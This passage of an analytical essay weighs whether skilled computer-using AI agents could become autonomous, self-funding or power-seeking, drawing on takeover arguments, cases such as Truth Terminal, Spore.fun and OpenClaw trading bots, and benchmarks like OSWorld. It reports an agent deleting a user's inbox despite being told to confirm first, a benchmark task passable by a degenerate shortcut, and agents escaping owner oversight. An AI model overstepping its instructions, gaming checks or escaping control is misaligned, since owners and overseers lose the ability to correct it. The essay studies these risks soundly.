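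Showing that power would be useful to an agent falls far short of showing that the agent would disempower people to get it. More money would help the bookkeeper with most things she wants, and she has the firm's bank password, but she doesn't rob the firm because she has a conscience, likes her colleagues and fears prison. An agent might have nothing equivalent, so Thorstad's criticism doesn't prove that agents are safe. But it does mean that anyone who expects them to seek power needs evidence about what goals they have and what they do to achieve them, not just a list of things that power would help with.

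A shorter chain of conditions shows what better computer use might do. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the conditions above it hold. The first column of figures is the starting point, and the other three show different effects of improving agents' skills.

| Condition | Start | Only skill changes | Skill raises the other risks | Skill also makes agents safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
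| Agents have the skill to run a business without help | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Someone lets them do it unattended, with money | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| They keep pursuing a goal that people would reject | 10% | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| Nobody stops them before they do serious damage | 20% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| **All four conditions hold** | **0.4%** | **1%** | **6%** | **0.4%** |

If only skill changes, the risk can rise from 0.4% to at most 1%, because the other three conditions have a combined probability of 1%. This limit is the mathematical basis for the view that capability changes little. Once agents are certain to have the skill, further improvement adds no risk unless it affects the other conditions. Halving the chance that agents pursue a harmful goal would halve the risk at any level of skill.

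But it probably would affect them, most clearly the second row, since a firm is more likely to leave an agent alone if it is reliable, and checking is harder to justify when agents are better. If the improvement in skill also raised that row from 50% to 80% but left the rest unchanged, the total would be 1.6%, four times the starting figure. If more skilled agents were also harder to stop and more likely to keep pursuing a bad goal, the total would be 6%, fifteen times the starting figure.

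Skill could also make agents safer. An agent that understands its instructions better may be less likely to pursue something its owner would reject, and the owner can use equally skilled agents to watch for fraud. In the last column, these benefits exactly cancel the effects of greater skill and autonomy, so the total returns to 0.4%. I chose the figures to produce this result, but the arithmetic doesn't rule it out.

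The multiplication is sound as long as each probability takes the earlier conditions into account. It would be a mistake to take the last three figures from experience with weaker agents and assume they will stay the same for better ones. Anyone who says that capability alone changes little is making that assumption, perhaps without noticing. Long chains can also mislead, because almost any event can be made to look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a probability somewhat below 100%.

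### What follows from "it could"

Karnofsky's thought experiment assumes that AI systems are already trying to overthrow humanity. Even if he is right that they would succeed, that doesn't establish how likely they are to try.

He knows this, and says he will discuss AI's possible motives in later posts. He replies in Cold Takes that people who accept the first claim should already be worried, before they analyse how an AI might develop its own goals, because the burden of proof then falls on whoever says the AI is safe.

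Most countries have an army that could overthrow the government. Hardly anyone predicts a coup from that fact alone, but sensible governments still control the army's budget, choose its commanders and watch for plots. Karnofsky's argument is similarly a poor basis for a forecast but a good reason to demand safeguards, because even a 1% chance of losing everything would justify a lot of precaution.

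This also explains part of Karnofsky's disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. According to its introduction, *AI as Normal Technology* aims to describe the median outcome. Karnofsky could accept their description of that outcome and still worry about a less likely but much worse one.

His reply is weaker for general computer use because it depends on the first claim, which he defends for a population of hundreds of millions of AI systems working together. One agent that is as good with a computer as a bookkeeper could do about as much damage as a dishonest bookkeeper, so nobody needs to prove that it won't end civilisation before using it. The burden of proof shifts only when there are a great many such agents or they are much more capable. Companies running that many agents for profit would also decide how closely to supervise them and what to tell them to do.

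## The case that people will supply the autonomy and the goals

An agent doesn't need goals of its own if a person tells it to make money and stops watching it. People who take this third position can agree that skill with a computer gives an agent neither permission nor a goal, because they expect people to supply both. Qu and colleagues argue for much of this position, and Karnofsky's account of AI in companies supports another part.

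Giving an agent a lasting goal is technically easy. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", which Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, describes as a loop that wakes the agent at set intervals to look for work and do it. If the standing instruction is "make money", the agent starts with the same aim each time it wakes, and no sum of money completes the job. *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, a BBC article (Walker, 2025), quotes Fabian Stelzer, who founded a platform for building agents, as saying that today's models don't want anything and are "kind of dead" when nobody is prompting them. He may well be right, but a loop like OpenClaw's can do the prompting instead of a person.

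People could supply the autonomy in two ways. Firms might keep ownership of an agent but hand it more and more decisions, because checking them is slow and costly. Or someone might release an agent with some money and never come back to it.

### Why a firm would stop checking

The appendix to Karnofsky's Cold Takes post describes how companies might hand control to AI systems in the situation he expects. They first use the systems for research and trading, then bring them into high-level decisions, and perhaps let them operate vehicles and military drones. The handover doesn't depend on his assumption that the systems are hostile, because people choose each step for commercial reasons.

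The small firm could go the same way without ever deciding to set its agent free. Let s be the cost of checking an hour of the agent's work, which was £5 in the earlier example. Let p be the chance that the hour contains a mistake that a check would catch, and D the firm's loss if nobody catches it. Checking saves money only if

p × D > s

Suppose, using invented figures, that checking an hour of the agent's work costs the firm £5 and an unchecked mistake costs it £200. If the agent makes a mistake in 10% of hours, an unchecked hour costs £20 on average, so the owner keeps checking. If the rate falls to 1%, an unchecked hour costs only £2, so she has reason to stop checking, and the agent gains autonomy just by becoming more accurate.

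This calculation leaves out other people's losses and rare disasters, such as an emptied bank account, which would make D much larger. If each mistake also costs a supplier £2,000 that the firm never has to pay, an unchecked hour at the 1% rate costs the firm and the supplier £22 in total, but the owner still saves money by not checking.

An owner who is tired of approving an agent's actions can sometimes let it act alone by changing a setting, without changing the model. LLMBase's *Polymarket Trading Bot OpenClaw Skill* describes an add-on that lets an agent bet on Polymarket, a website for betting on future events. Its instructions have the agent trade when the user approves, "or autonomously if configured".

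A firm that has stopped checking its agent's work still pays for the agent, and can start checking again after a bad month. Resuming will be harder if the firm has dismissed the bookkeeper who knew how to do the work.

### Releasing an agent and walking away

Qu and colleagues call the second route "launch-and-detach". In the strict sense, they use the term only for agents at the highest of their four levels, which no longer depend on what their developers intend. Anyone can launch a weaker agent and leave it running, but it will stop when its money runs out or its hosting company closes the account.

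Qu and colleagues give a financial reason why a developer might give up control of an agent that earns money. They argue that many of the risks to a deployed agent come from platforms, which suspend accounts, limit how heavily software can use their services, and change their rules, so an agent that doesn't need any one platform may earn more in the long run. This is only half convincing, because an agent can be independent of platforms while its developer still controls it. A developer who wanted the income could spread the agent across five hosting companies and keep all the passwords.

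Motives other than profit better explain why someone would release an agent and leave it to run on its own. Qu and colleagues suggest that some developers will release agents as open-ended experiments. They compare this with Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and the GNU free-software project, whose creators weren't mainly seeking profit. They also mention ideology and malice as motives.

The developer Sigil Wen gives an ideological reason for making AI autonomous. In February 2026 he was promoting Automaton, an open-source agent meant to pay for its own computing, improve itself and start copies of itself. According to BestHub's *Web 4.0*, a summary of his essay, he regards human confirmation as a bottleneck to remove. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), he also presented the project as a safety measure, arguing that it is better to build autonomous AI openly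 than behind closed doors. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected that Ethereum should provide guardrails for AI rather than a launchpad for unchecked autonomy.

MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reported more than 18,000 registered Automaton agents within days. That is evidence that many people want to try this, but not that the agents can support themselves. People were also speculating on a coin named after the project, which may explain some of the interest. Bankless wrote that nobody had verified that the computing service behind Automaton would work at a meaningful scale.

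### Who gets the income

Qu and colleagues describe three ways in which an agent's copies could share their income with the developer.

| Arrangement | Who holds the earnings | What the developer gets | How the developer can stop the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent wallets | Each copy, in its own wallet | Nothing | Has no financial means of doing so |
| Shared wallet | All the copies and the developer together | Whatever the developer takes out | By withdrawing the money |
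| Dual wallets, or "taxation" | Each copy has a private wallet and another that it shares with the developer | A fraction of any surplus above a set balance | Can empty only the shared wallet |

They expect shared and dual wallets to appear first, because both pay the developer. Theravadin's personal blog post *I Helped Build an AI That Can Die* describes a plan close to the taxation model. The human would take 20% of the profits as a silent investor and the agent would keep 80%.

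These arrangements weaken the argument that profit will lead developers to give up control. With a shared wallet, the developer is still the sponsor. Independent wallets remove the sponsor but pay the developer nothing, so they suit someone who isn't after money. Only the taxation model lets a developer profit without remaining the sponsor, and the regular payments might help investigators find the developer.

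### Truth Terminal

Qu and colleagues cite Truth Terminal, a chatbot that became rich in cryptocurrency, as a partial form of self-sovereign agent. They say it manages its own social media account and wallet, but its creator, Andy Ayrey, describes a much larger role for himself than this suggests.

Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher in New Zealand, built Truth Terminal on Meta's Llama model. It first posted on X on 17 June 2024. Walker reports that its program lets it open applications and browse the web, but that it can't post without Ayrey's input. If it is about to post something truly horrible, Ayrey prompts it for other responses and tries to choose the one that best represents its intent. He said that making it completely autonomous would be easy but "irresponsible". In CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he also describes choosing among branches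 of the model's output.

People gave Truth Terminal its money. In the summer of 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in Bitcoin as an unconditional grant. On 10 October an anonymous account replied to one of Truth Terminal's posts with a link to GOAT, a new memecoin (a cryptocurrency based on a joke). Ayrey asked the model several times whether it endorsed the coin, got a yes each time, and approved the post. Investors sent more coins, since a promotion could raise the price. About a week later the wallet held over $500,000, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* Walker puts its peak in 2025 at about $50 million in one passage and over $66 million in another.

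Ayrey also held the money. IQ.wiki quotes a post in which he said he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity. He has since set up a non-profit, the Truth Collective, to own the wallets until AI systems can own property.

*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) says that Truth Terminal issued GOAT itself, which would make it look much more independent, but Walker's more detailed account contradicts this. A person controlled the money and approved the post that brought most of it in, so Truth Terminal is weak evidence that agents can act alone. It is better evidence about what people will do, since strangers gave a chatbot millions of dollars and its owner wants it to eventually own itself.

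### Spore.fun

Other developers gave up much more control. On 29 October 2024, Nous Research released TEE_HEE, an agent that had sole control of its X account and could send and receive ether, Ethereum's currency. It ran in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip that hides the program and its keys even from the machine's owner, so its makers could offer proof that no person was writing its posts.

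Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024. It used the same kind of hardware, but its agents also had to pay for their own computing. Hu and Rong followed it for four months, reading 17,214 posts by the first agent, tracing transactions and interviewing core developers. Each agent issued a memecoin, promoted it on X and paid its server rent from the proceeds. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the software created a child agent with randomly altered settings. If the coin did not reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent shut itself down.

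The first agent had 13 descendants over the next four generations. By 18 May 2025, only the original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet.

These agents held their own keys, and nobody approved their individual posts or payments. Hu and Rong found that developers still intervened at important moments, although Phala says the agents evolve without human intervention. The developers changed the coin launch procedure twice because traders known as snipers were ruining launches by buying up each new coin the moment it appeared. They also kept a kill switch that could end any agent, and X could suspend the agents' accounts.

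People also supplied the goals, since survival and reproduction were rules in the software. But people other than the developers influenced what the agents did too. The first two children, Adam and Eve, had identical code, yet when a developer suggested letting the community help design their offspring, Adam posted against the idea and Eve posted in favor of it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the conversations each had stored and to chance, not to any intent. Hostile users also got an agent to repeat an insult by sending it the same phrase many times. An owner who abandons an agent like this leaves it open to influence from anyone who can message it.

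### Making money with OpenClaw

In early 2026, people began to give OpenClaw agents small sums and tell them to earn more. One blogger gave an agent $50 and told it to cover the cost of running its own model or be shut down. KOCPC's *Can't make API fees?* (2026) claims the agent made $2,900 in two days. The threat gave the agent an explicit survival goal, but the blogger had provided the money and could still turn the agent off.

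The larger profits are hard to believe. The World Mag's *OpenClaw Polymarket Bot Made $116K in a Day* says an agent made $116,280.60 from 52 trades between 12 and 13 February. A promotional page, *How an OpenClaw Bot Made $115K in One Week on Polymarket* (2026), reports almost the same profit over a week. Losses probably attract less publicity, though BingX's *Claude turns $1,000 into $14,216 on Polymarket in 48 hours* repeats a viral claim that an OpenClaw agent lost all of its $1,000 in two days.

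Such an agent has a sponsor from the start. OpenSkillIndex's *polyclawster-agent* describes an add-on that has the agent create a wallet and give its address to the user, who puts money in. The user can then ask for a single bet, such as $5 on the price of Bitcoin. Users may also watch more closely than the headlines suggest. In Filthy Monkey, a newsletter written in the voice of an AI agent, an owner called Paul asks for autonomous trading, which makes no real profit, and he keeps finding faults in the agent's work within a minute.

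Lobstar Wilde, another trading agent, had more freedom. SolanaFloor reported that Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave it a wallet with $50,000 of the cryptocurrency Solana on 20 February 2026 and told it to make no mistakes. Its goal was to turn the money into $1 million. When a stranger on X asked for 4 SOL, a small amount of Solana, for his uncle's tetanus treatment, the agent sent him all it held of its own memecoin, worth about $441,000 on paper. *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* (Oramas, 2026) gives a lower value at the time of the transfer and says the stranger could sell the coins for only about $40,000.

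Accounts of the cause differ. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, attributes the transfer to a misreading of the request. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) attributes it to a crash that erased the agent's record of its balance. Either way, Pash had supplied the goal and the autonomy, and the agent was not competent enough to use them well.

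None of these people had given up all control over an agent that could support itself for long. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), points out that a wallet doesn't free an agent from operators who can shut down its model or servers. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) finds that existing projects cluster around agents that give advice or trade within fixed permissions, and that self-funding agents are among the rarest.

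### Owners who want control

Most owners have good reasons not to leave their agents unattended. They want the income, and courts generally hold developers or operators liable for harm that software causes. They also quickly learn what losing control is like. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted a user who had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

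Liability can also correct the firm's calculation about checking. Let H be the harm to other people from a mistake, and f the chance that they can make the owner pay for it. Checking is now worthwhile if

p × (D + f × H) > s

With the earlier figures and an error rate of 1%, the firm has a reason to resume checking once f exceeds 15%. That seems achievable for a registered company with a bank account and a known address.

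For an anonymous developer, f may be close to zero. Qu and colleagues similarly reply that the liability argument assumes an owner who can be identified and held accountable. An agent may keep running after its owner has lost interest or control, and legal risk may not deter people who act from ideology or malice, especially if releasing an agent is cheap. Kevin Munger, a political scientist, told Walker that he expects cybercriminals to be the first to force AI on the public. A criminal might want an untraceable agent even if he has to give up control of it.

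The reply holds even if such people are rare. If a million people ran money-making agents and one in 10,000 abandoned theirs with funds to spend, there would be 100 agents without an owner. Qu and colleagues add that rare systems can still matter, as early computer viruses did. But abandoning an agent is much easier than building one that can survive being abandoned. Even with developers defending them against snipers, all but one of Spore.fun's agents disappeared within five months.

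### Common ground with the other two views

This position agrees with the threshold view that skill matters, but for a different reason. Better computer use makes an agent worth running unsupervised, so a firm drops its checks and an experimenter expects the agent to keep going for more than a few days. The change could still be gradual, because different owners would stop supervising their agents at different times.

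The case also incorporates Narayanan and Kapoor's point that people decide how much power an agent gets when they deploy it. Payment limits and approval rules would work on most of the agents described here if their owners used them, but there is disagreement about how many owners will. Wen set out to build an agent that keeps transforming itself, and thousands of people registered to try it, though Drexler thought the incentives to build such agents were remarkably small. He may be right about profit-seeking firms.

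## Whether AI systems already use computers as well as people

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.4 model had completed 75.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a widely used test of computer use, compared with 72.4% for people. If the threshold is human-level computer use, GPT-5.4 may have crossed it. But the typical task in the test takes a person about two minutes, and the best agents of mid-2026 still failed at most work that takes hours.

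### OSWorld and its human testers

OSWorld-Verified is a corrected version of OSWorld, which came out in April 2024 with 369 tasks. For each task, the agent gets a plain-language instruction and a simulated computer running Linux, with programs such as the Chrome browser and the LibreOffice office suite. The agent might have to duplicate two slides in a presentation or fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet. According to *OSWorld*, 268 of the tasks use one application and 101 use several. Thirty are impossible, often because the program lacks the necessary feature, and the agent passes these by saying so.

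A script then checks the computer to see whether the agent has succeeded. If the instruction was to delete Amazon's cookies, for example, the script looks for those cookies in the browser. The agent can use any method, but the scripts aren't always right. Epoch AI found a task about zooming out of a spreadsheet that an agent could pass by shrinking the page to a useless 10%. In a car-hire task, the script rejected any search that wasn't set for noon, though the instruction didn't mention a time.

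The human testers were computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or the software before. They completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds per task. Epoch AI assumes they failed the rest because of a mixture of unclear instructions, lack of motivation and faulty tasks. A bookkeeper would probably complete far more than 72% of such tasks in the accounting program she uses every day.

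### How much the crossing means

OpenAI's human figure matches the one from 2024, but XLANG Lab, which runs the test, revised most of the instructions and scoring scripts for the Verified version in July 2025. People might do better on the corrected tasks, so the comparison isn't quite fair to them. The margin of 2.6 percentage points is also small. It equals about nine of the 361 tasks that most evaluations use, while Epoch AI judged that roughly 10% of the tasks, or about 36, had serious errors.

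Test settings can change a model's score by more than the gap between the model and human testers. OpenAI had previously reported 64.7% for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, well below the human testers' score. When OpenAI let the same model see screenshots at their original resolution, its score rose to 74.0%, slightly above theirs.

In October 2025, five months before OpenAI, a smaller company called AGI, Inc. claimed to have passed the human score. It announced 76.3% for AGI-0, apparently a model built for computer use. The result later disappeared from the official leaderboard, and some people suspected that the company had trained the model on the test. *OSWorld* distinguishes specialised models, trained only to operate computers, from general ones. Even a genuine result from a specialised model would matter less to the threshold argument than one from a general model such as GPT-5.4,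 which can also write contracts and check accounts.

*OSWorld 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% by June 2026, which is 11 points above the human testers. With a lead that large, the exact date when agents passed the testers hardly matters. On short desktop tasks, the best agents very probably beat people who are new to the software.

Epoch AI thinks even a near-perfect score would show only that an agent can handle simple, realistic tasks in popular open-source programs. The median task takes six actions, and only about 5% take more than 50. Only a little over half of the tasks depend on the graphical interface, and the rest can be done largely with typed commands and scripts. Epoch AI also saw models download packages for editing spreadsheets with code, even when the testers hadn't given them a tool for running code. Using code is a sensible way to edit a spreadsheet, but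 it won't help on a supplier's website that offers only buttons and forms.

OpenAI's announcement includes some evidence from websites like that. A customer describes testing GPT-5.4 on about 30,000 portals for property taxes and homeowners' associations, and reports that it succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time and always within three. Earlier models had managed roughly 73% to 79%. OpenAI chose this comment to promote its product, so the evidence is not independent. Still, it suggests that the ability to operate a computer may no longer be what limits agents in repetitive office work.

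### When the work takes hours

XLANG Lab released a much harder test, *OSWorld 2.0*, in June 2026. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the original tasks. The lab built its own versions of 31 websites, including an email service and a bank, so it could control what happened on them. In some tasks, new messages arrive while the agent is working, and in others the agent has to ask a simulated user for information it can't find elsewhere.

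One task resembles the small firm's paperwork. The agent has to record approved purchases in a spreadsheet while following messages in a team chat. One message overrides an earlier instruction, and a later one changes the budget and the rules about suppliers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 could both operate the software, but neither got the purchases right. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval in another program.

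XLANG Lab gives each agent two scores. The full-completion score counts only the tasks that the agent finishes correctly. The partial score also gives credit for the parts it gets right, using an average of 27 checks per task. These were the best results at launch:

| Model | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

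Partial credit can make an agent look much more useful than it is. The tasks that Opus 4.8 completed earned full credit, so the average credit for the ones it didn't complete was

(54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) ≈ 43%

If the firm's agent matches an invoice to the right order, checks the amount and then pays the wrong supplier, it might earn more credit than that, but the firm has still lost its money.

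Stronger models have come out since the launch, so these scores may understate what agents can do by late 2026. Later scores may not be directly comparable, because developers can give an agent extra tools as well as a better model. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, describes a system that runs commands directly as well as using the screen, whereas most of XLANG Lab's own agents could use only the screen.

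Agents did worse as the tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models that XLANG Lab compared by task length got above 10% on tasks of around two and a half hours, and none completed a task longer than 163 minutes.

Agents also struggled with short tasks, averaging more than 70% of the credit on only one in nine of those that a skilled person finishes within half an hour. In one booking task, a pop-up advertisement drifts across the page. A person closes it easily, but the close button moves while the agent is still analyzing its screenshot, so its click misses.

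### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could produce work acceptable to a paying client, who may reject work that looks amateurish even if it has no errors. It used 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, including animated advertisements, floor plans, 3D models and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, who supplied the brief, the input files and their own finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

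Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as equally good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed on six projects, a rate of 2.5%. Across all the agents, the judges found poor quality in 46% of the work, corrupted files in 18% and missing parts in 36%, including videos that ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

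The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had raised the best rate to 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave 16.1% for Fable 5. The lower figure is probably a correction, since the Center's page now shows it. It also matches 38 successes out of 240 projects, while no whole number of successes out of 240 gives 16.1%.

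Some of the rise came from better working conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that agents in the first tests had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. But Fable 5 did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8 under nearly the same conditions. The main difference was that the Center let Fable 5 spend $150 per project instead of $50, because it costs more to run. Better models therefore probably account for much of the improvement.

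The Center also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted the AI judge to agree with people about older models, but the AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the 6.25% that people had passed. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around to catch this, and agents lack that skill. An agent selling such work without supervision would have the same trouble checking it before sending it to the client.

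The index may exaggerate how far agents are from doing the bookkeeper's job. Brand and Burnham note that the researchers chose projects people could judge by looking or listening, so the selection leans towards multimedia work. The professional's version also counts as a success by definition, though a second freelancer with the same brief wouldn't always match it. But the index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and agents might do worse on those.

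### Why agents can match people on small tasks and fail at whole jobs

The students' 72% seems too low to be the rate at which people get things right at work. If a 1.6-hour job consisted of 48 separate two-minute tasks, each with a 72% chance of success, someone who had to get them all right would finish the job about once in seven million attempts. Yet people finish jobs of that length every day, partly because they notice and fix their mistakes or ask what the instruction meant.

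Let e be the chance of making a mistake in each part of a job, r the chance of noticing and fixing it before it does any harm, and n the number of parts. If the parts are independent, the chance of completing the whole job is

(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

Suppose the bookkeeper and the agent each make mistakes in 10% of the parts of a 48-part job. If she fixes 90% of her mistakes and the agent fixes half of its own, she completes the job 62% of the time and the agent 9%. Both would score 90% on a short test that left no room for corrections.

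These figures are invented, but they fit what XLANG Lab saw. Its agents devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from errors and repairing them. Some noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway.

This explanation fits the Remote Labor Index less well, because agents there were about as successful on long projects as on short ones. The Center's examples suggest that the hours a person needs are a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to make a mistake. Agents can produce digital art and code in minutes that would take a person hours, but current agents still can't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly.

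Agents can match professionals at some work that takes most of a day. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 equalled or beat professionals in 83.0% of comparisons on GDPval, its own test of work from 44 occupations. Brand and Burnham estimate that these tasks take people seven hours on average. But the tasks are mostly research and writing, and the agent gets a complete description of the job at the start. Agents seem to have much more trouble when they must piece together facts from several programs, when the facts change during the task, or when they can't tell whether the result looks right.

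A bookkeeper does both kinds of work. Drafting a financial report from a complete set of figures is close to a GDPval task, while finding out why a supplier has sent two different invoices is closer to OSWorld 2.0. Brand and Burnham think that even very high scores on tests like GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would mainly change how people work. The bookkeeper would spend less time producing reports and more time planning, delegating and checking the agent's work.

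### What the crossing did not bring

The threshold argument starts from an agent that can do any remote job. In the four months after OpenAI's announcement, the best agents fully completed about a fifth of XLANG Lab's long tasks and less than a sixth of the freelance projects. Outscoring the students on OSWorld did not mean agents could do any remote job, so that score does not mark the threshold.

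The argument could still be right, because it concerns agents that can carry out arbitrary tasks in ordinary software, and no agent in these tests came close to doing so reliably. This defence is fair, but it becomes less convincing if supporters use it each time an agent passes a test. They could avoid this by choosing a benchmark score in advance, such as 80% full completion on OSWorld 2.0, and saying what they expect agents to do within a year of reaching it.

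Even a perfect score on any of these tests cannot show whether an agent would become independent, because the testers provide the computer, the accounts and the task, and the test ends when the agent submits its work.

An agent with a low average score may still be able to earn money. It needs only one kind of work that it does well enough to sell, provided the income covers its costs. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, the few successes included sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

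The scores are also quickly going out of date. The best automation rate was about 4% in February 2026 and nearly four times as high by July. Even if better working conditions explain part of that rise, agents' failures in mid-2026 are weak evidence about what they will be able to do in 2027.

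## Whether an agent can earn more than it costs to run

An agent that does mediocre work can support itself if the work is cheap to produce, while one that does excellent work can still go broke. Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding once it expects to earn at least as much as it spends, which puts it at the second of their four levels. They write the condition as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

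E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week, and the other terms are its costs over the same period:

- C_inf is the cost of inference, which means running the model. The agent pays a model company for each token or rents the processors itself.
- C_tool covers other paid services, such as a search engine or an image generator.
- C_cloud covers the server the agent runs on and storage for its files.
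- C_tx covers transaction fees. Qu and colleagues have cryptocurrency payments in mind, but a marketplace's commission would belong here too.
- C_retry covers failures, such as the tokens an agent uses on a job that it then has to start again.

Suppose an agent spends $20 a day on its model, $4 on tools, $3 on a server, $1 on fees and $7 on failed attempts. To break even, it has to bring in $35 a day on average, which is much less than a bookkeeper needs to live on. But this total leaves out finding customers, paying refunds, and unpaid help from people.

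Running costs differ a lot between agents. Qu and colleagues say the model MiniMax M2.5 can run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations, but warn that frameworks such as OpenClaw can use so many tokens that they become expensive. They also point out that no thorough benchmark measures revenue and cost together. An agent can get full marks for completing a task even if it spent more than the task was worth.

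### Selling freelance work

The 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index were worth about $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Suppose clients accept 16% of an agent's work, which is close to the best rate in July 2026, and pay the full price for it. The agent's average income per attempt is then

0.16 × $600 = $96

If Claude Fable 5, the model with that rate, used its whole $150 allowance on every project, it would lose $54 on the average attempt. Claude Opus 4.8, with its $50 allowance and lower success rate, would take in about $50 per attempt and roughly break even. The allowances are spending limits, not actual bills, so either model might do better.

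The calculation assumes that the agent succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones, that clients pay everything or nothing, and that another client is always waiting. The first assumption matters most, because half the projects cost $200 or less and a few expensive ones raise the average to $600. An agent that succeeded mainly on cheap projects would earn far less than $96 per attempt.

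The table shows what happens when the price, the acceptance rate and the cost change. The numbers are invented, except for those already given.

| Case | Price | Acceptance | Cost per attempt | Average profit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate spending | $600 | 16% | $50 | $46 |
| Spending up to Fable 5's limit | $600 | 16% | $150 | −$54 |
| A typical project instead of the average one | $200 | 16% | $50 | −$18 |
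| Competition halves the price | $300 | 16% | $50 | −$2 |
| Acceptance doubles | $600 | 32% | $150 | $42 |

Competition is likely, because anyone can rent the same model. If an agent could make $46 per attempt, other people would start similar agents and offer the work for less. Cheaper inference wouldn't protect the agent from this, since its competitors' costs would fall too.

Finding clients also costs money. If each bid for a job costs b, and the agent wins a share w of its bids, it spends b/w on average to get one job. With acceptance rate a, price P and cost C, its profit per attempt is

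a × P − C − b/w

If a bid costs $1 and the agent wins one job in 25, it spends $25 on bids for each job it wins, and the $46 profit in the first row falls to $21.

However, the agent may not keep winning one job in 25. At an acceptance rate of 16%, it disappoints about five clients out of six, and some of them will leave bad reviews. If it then wins only one job in 80, each job costs $80 to find and the agent loses $34 per attempt. It could avoid some bad reviews by submitting only its good work, but it would have to recognise which work is good, and the Center for AI Safety's AI judge was far too lenient.

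An agent that meets the break-even condition can still run out of money, because expected revenue is only an average. At a 16% acceptance rate, there is a 17% chance that the first ten attempts all fail. If each attempt costs $50, an agent that started with $500 would then be broke. Starting with $1,000 would pay for 20 attempts and cut the chance that they all fail to 3%. Qu and colleagues therefore expect a self-funding agent to hold a reserve against failures.

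### How failure makes long jobs expensive

A person who charges by the hour usually gets paid twice as much for a job that takes twice as long. An agent's costs can rise much faster than that, because it is more likely to fail at the longer job and may need several attempts.

Suppose an agent completes half of the jobs that take a person h hours, and that its chance of success halves again with every further h hours. This is what happens if it has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each part of the work. If an attempt costs c for every hour that a person would need, the average cost of completing a job of t hours is

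c × t × 2^(t/h)

The 2^(t/h) is the average number of attempts. If people charge w an hour for the same work, the agent is cheaper only when

t < h × log₂(w/c)

The next table assumes that the agent costs $10 an hour, a person charges $50 an hour, and h is 5 hours. All three figures are invented.

| Length of job for a person | Agent's chance of success | Agent's cost per completed job | Person's fee |
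|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 87% | $11 | $50 |
| 5 hours | 50% | $100 | $250 |
| 10 hours | 25% | $400 | $500 |
| 15 hours | 12.5% | $1,200 | $750 |
| 20 hours | 6.25% | $3,200 | $1,000 |

The agent can make money on jobs of up to about 11.6 hours. Halving its running costs would raise this limit to about 16.6 hours, while doubling h would raise it to about 23 hours. So making the agent more reliable does more to make long jobs profitable than making it cheaper to run.

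The table leaves out the cost of checking whether the agent has succeeded. If checking costs another $10 for each hour of work, the limit drops from 11.6 hours to 6.6. A freelance agent can leave the checking to its clients, but then it gets bad reviews when it fails.

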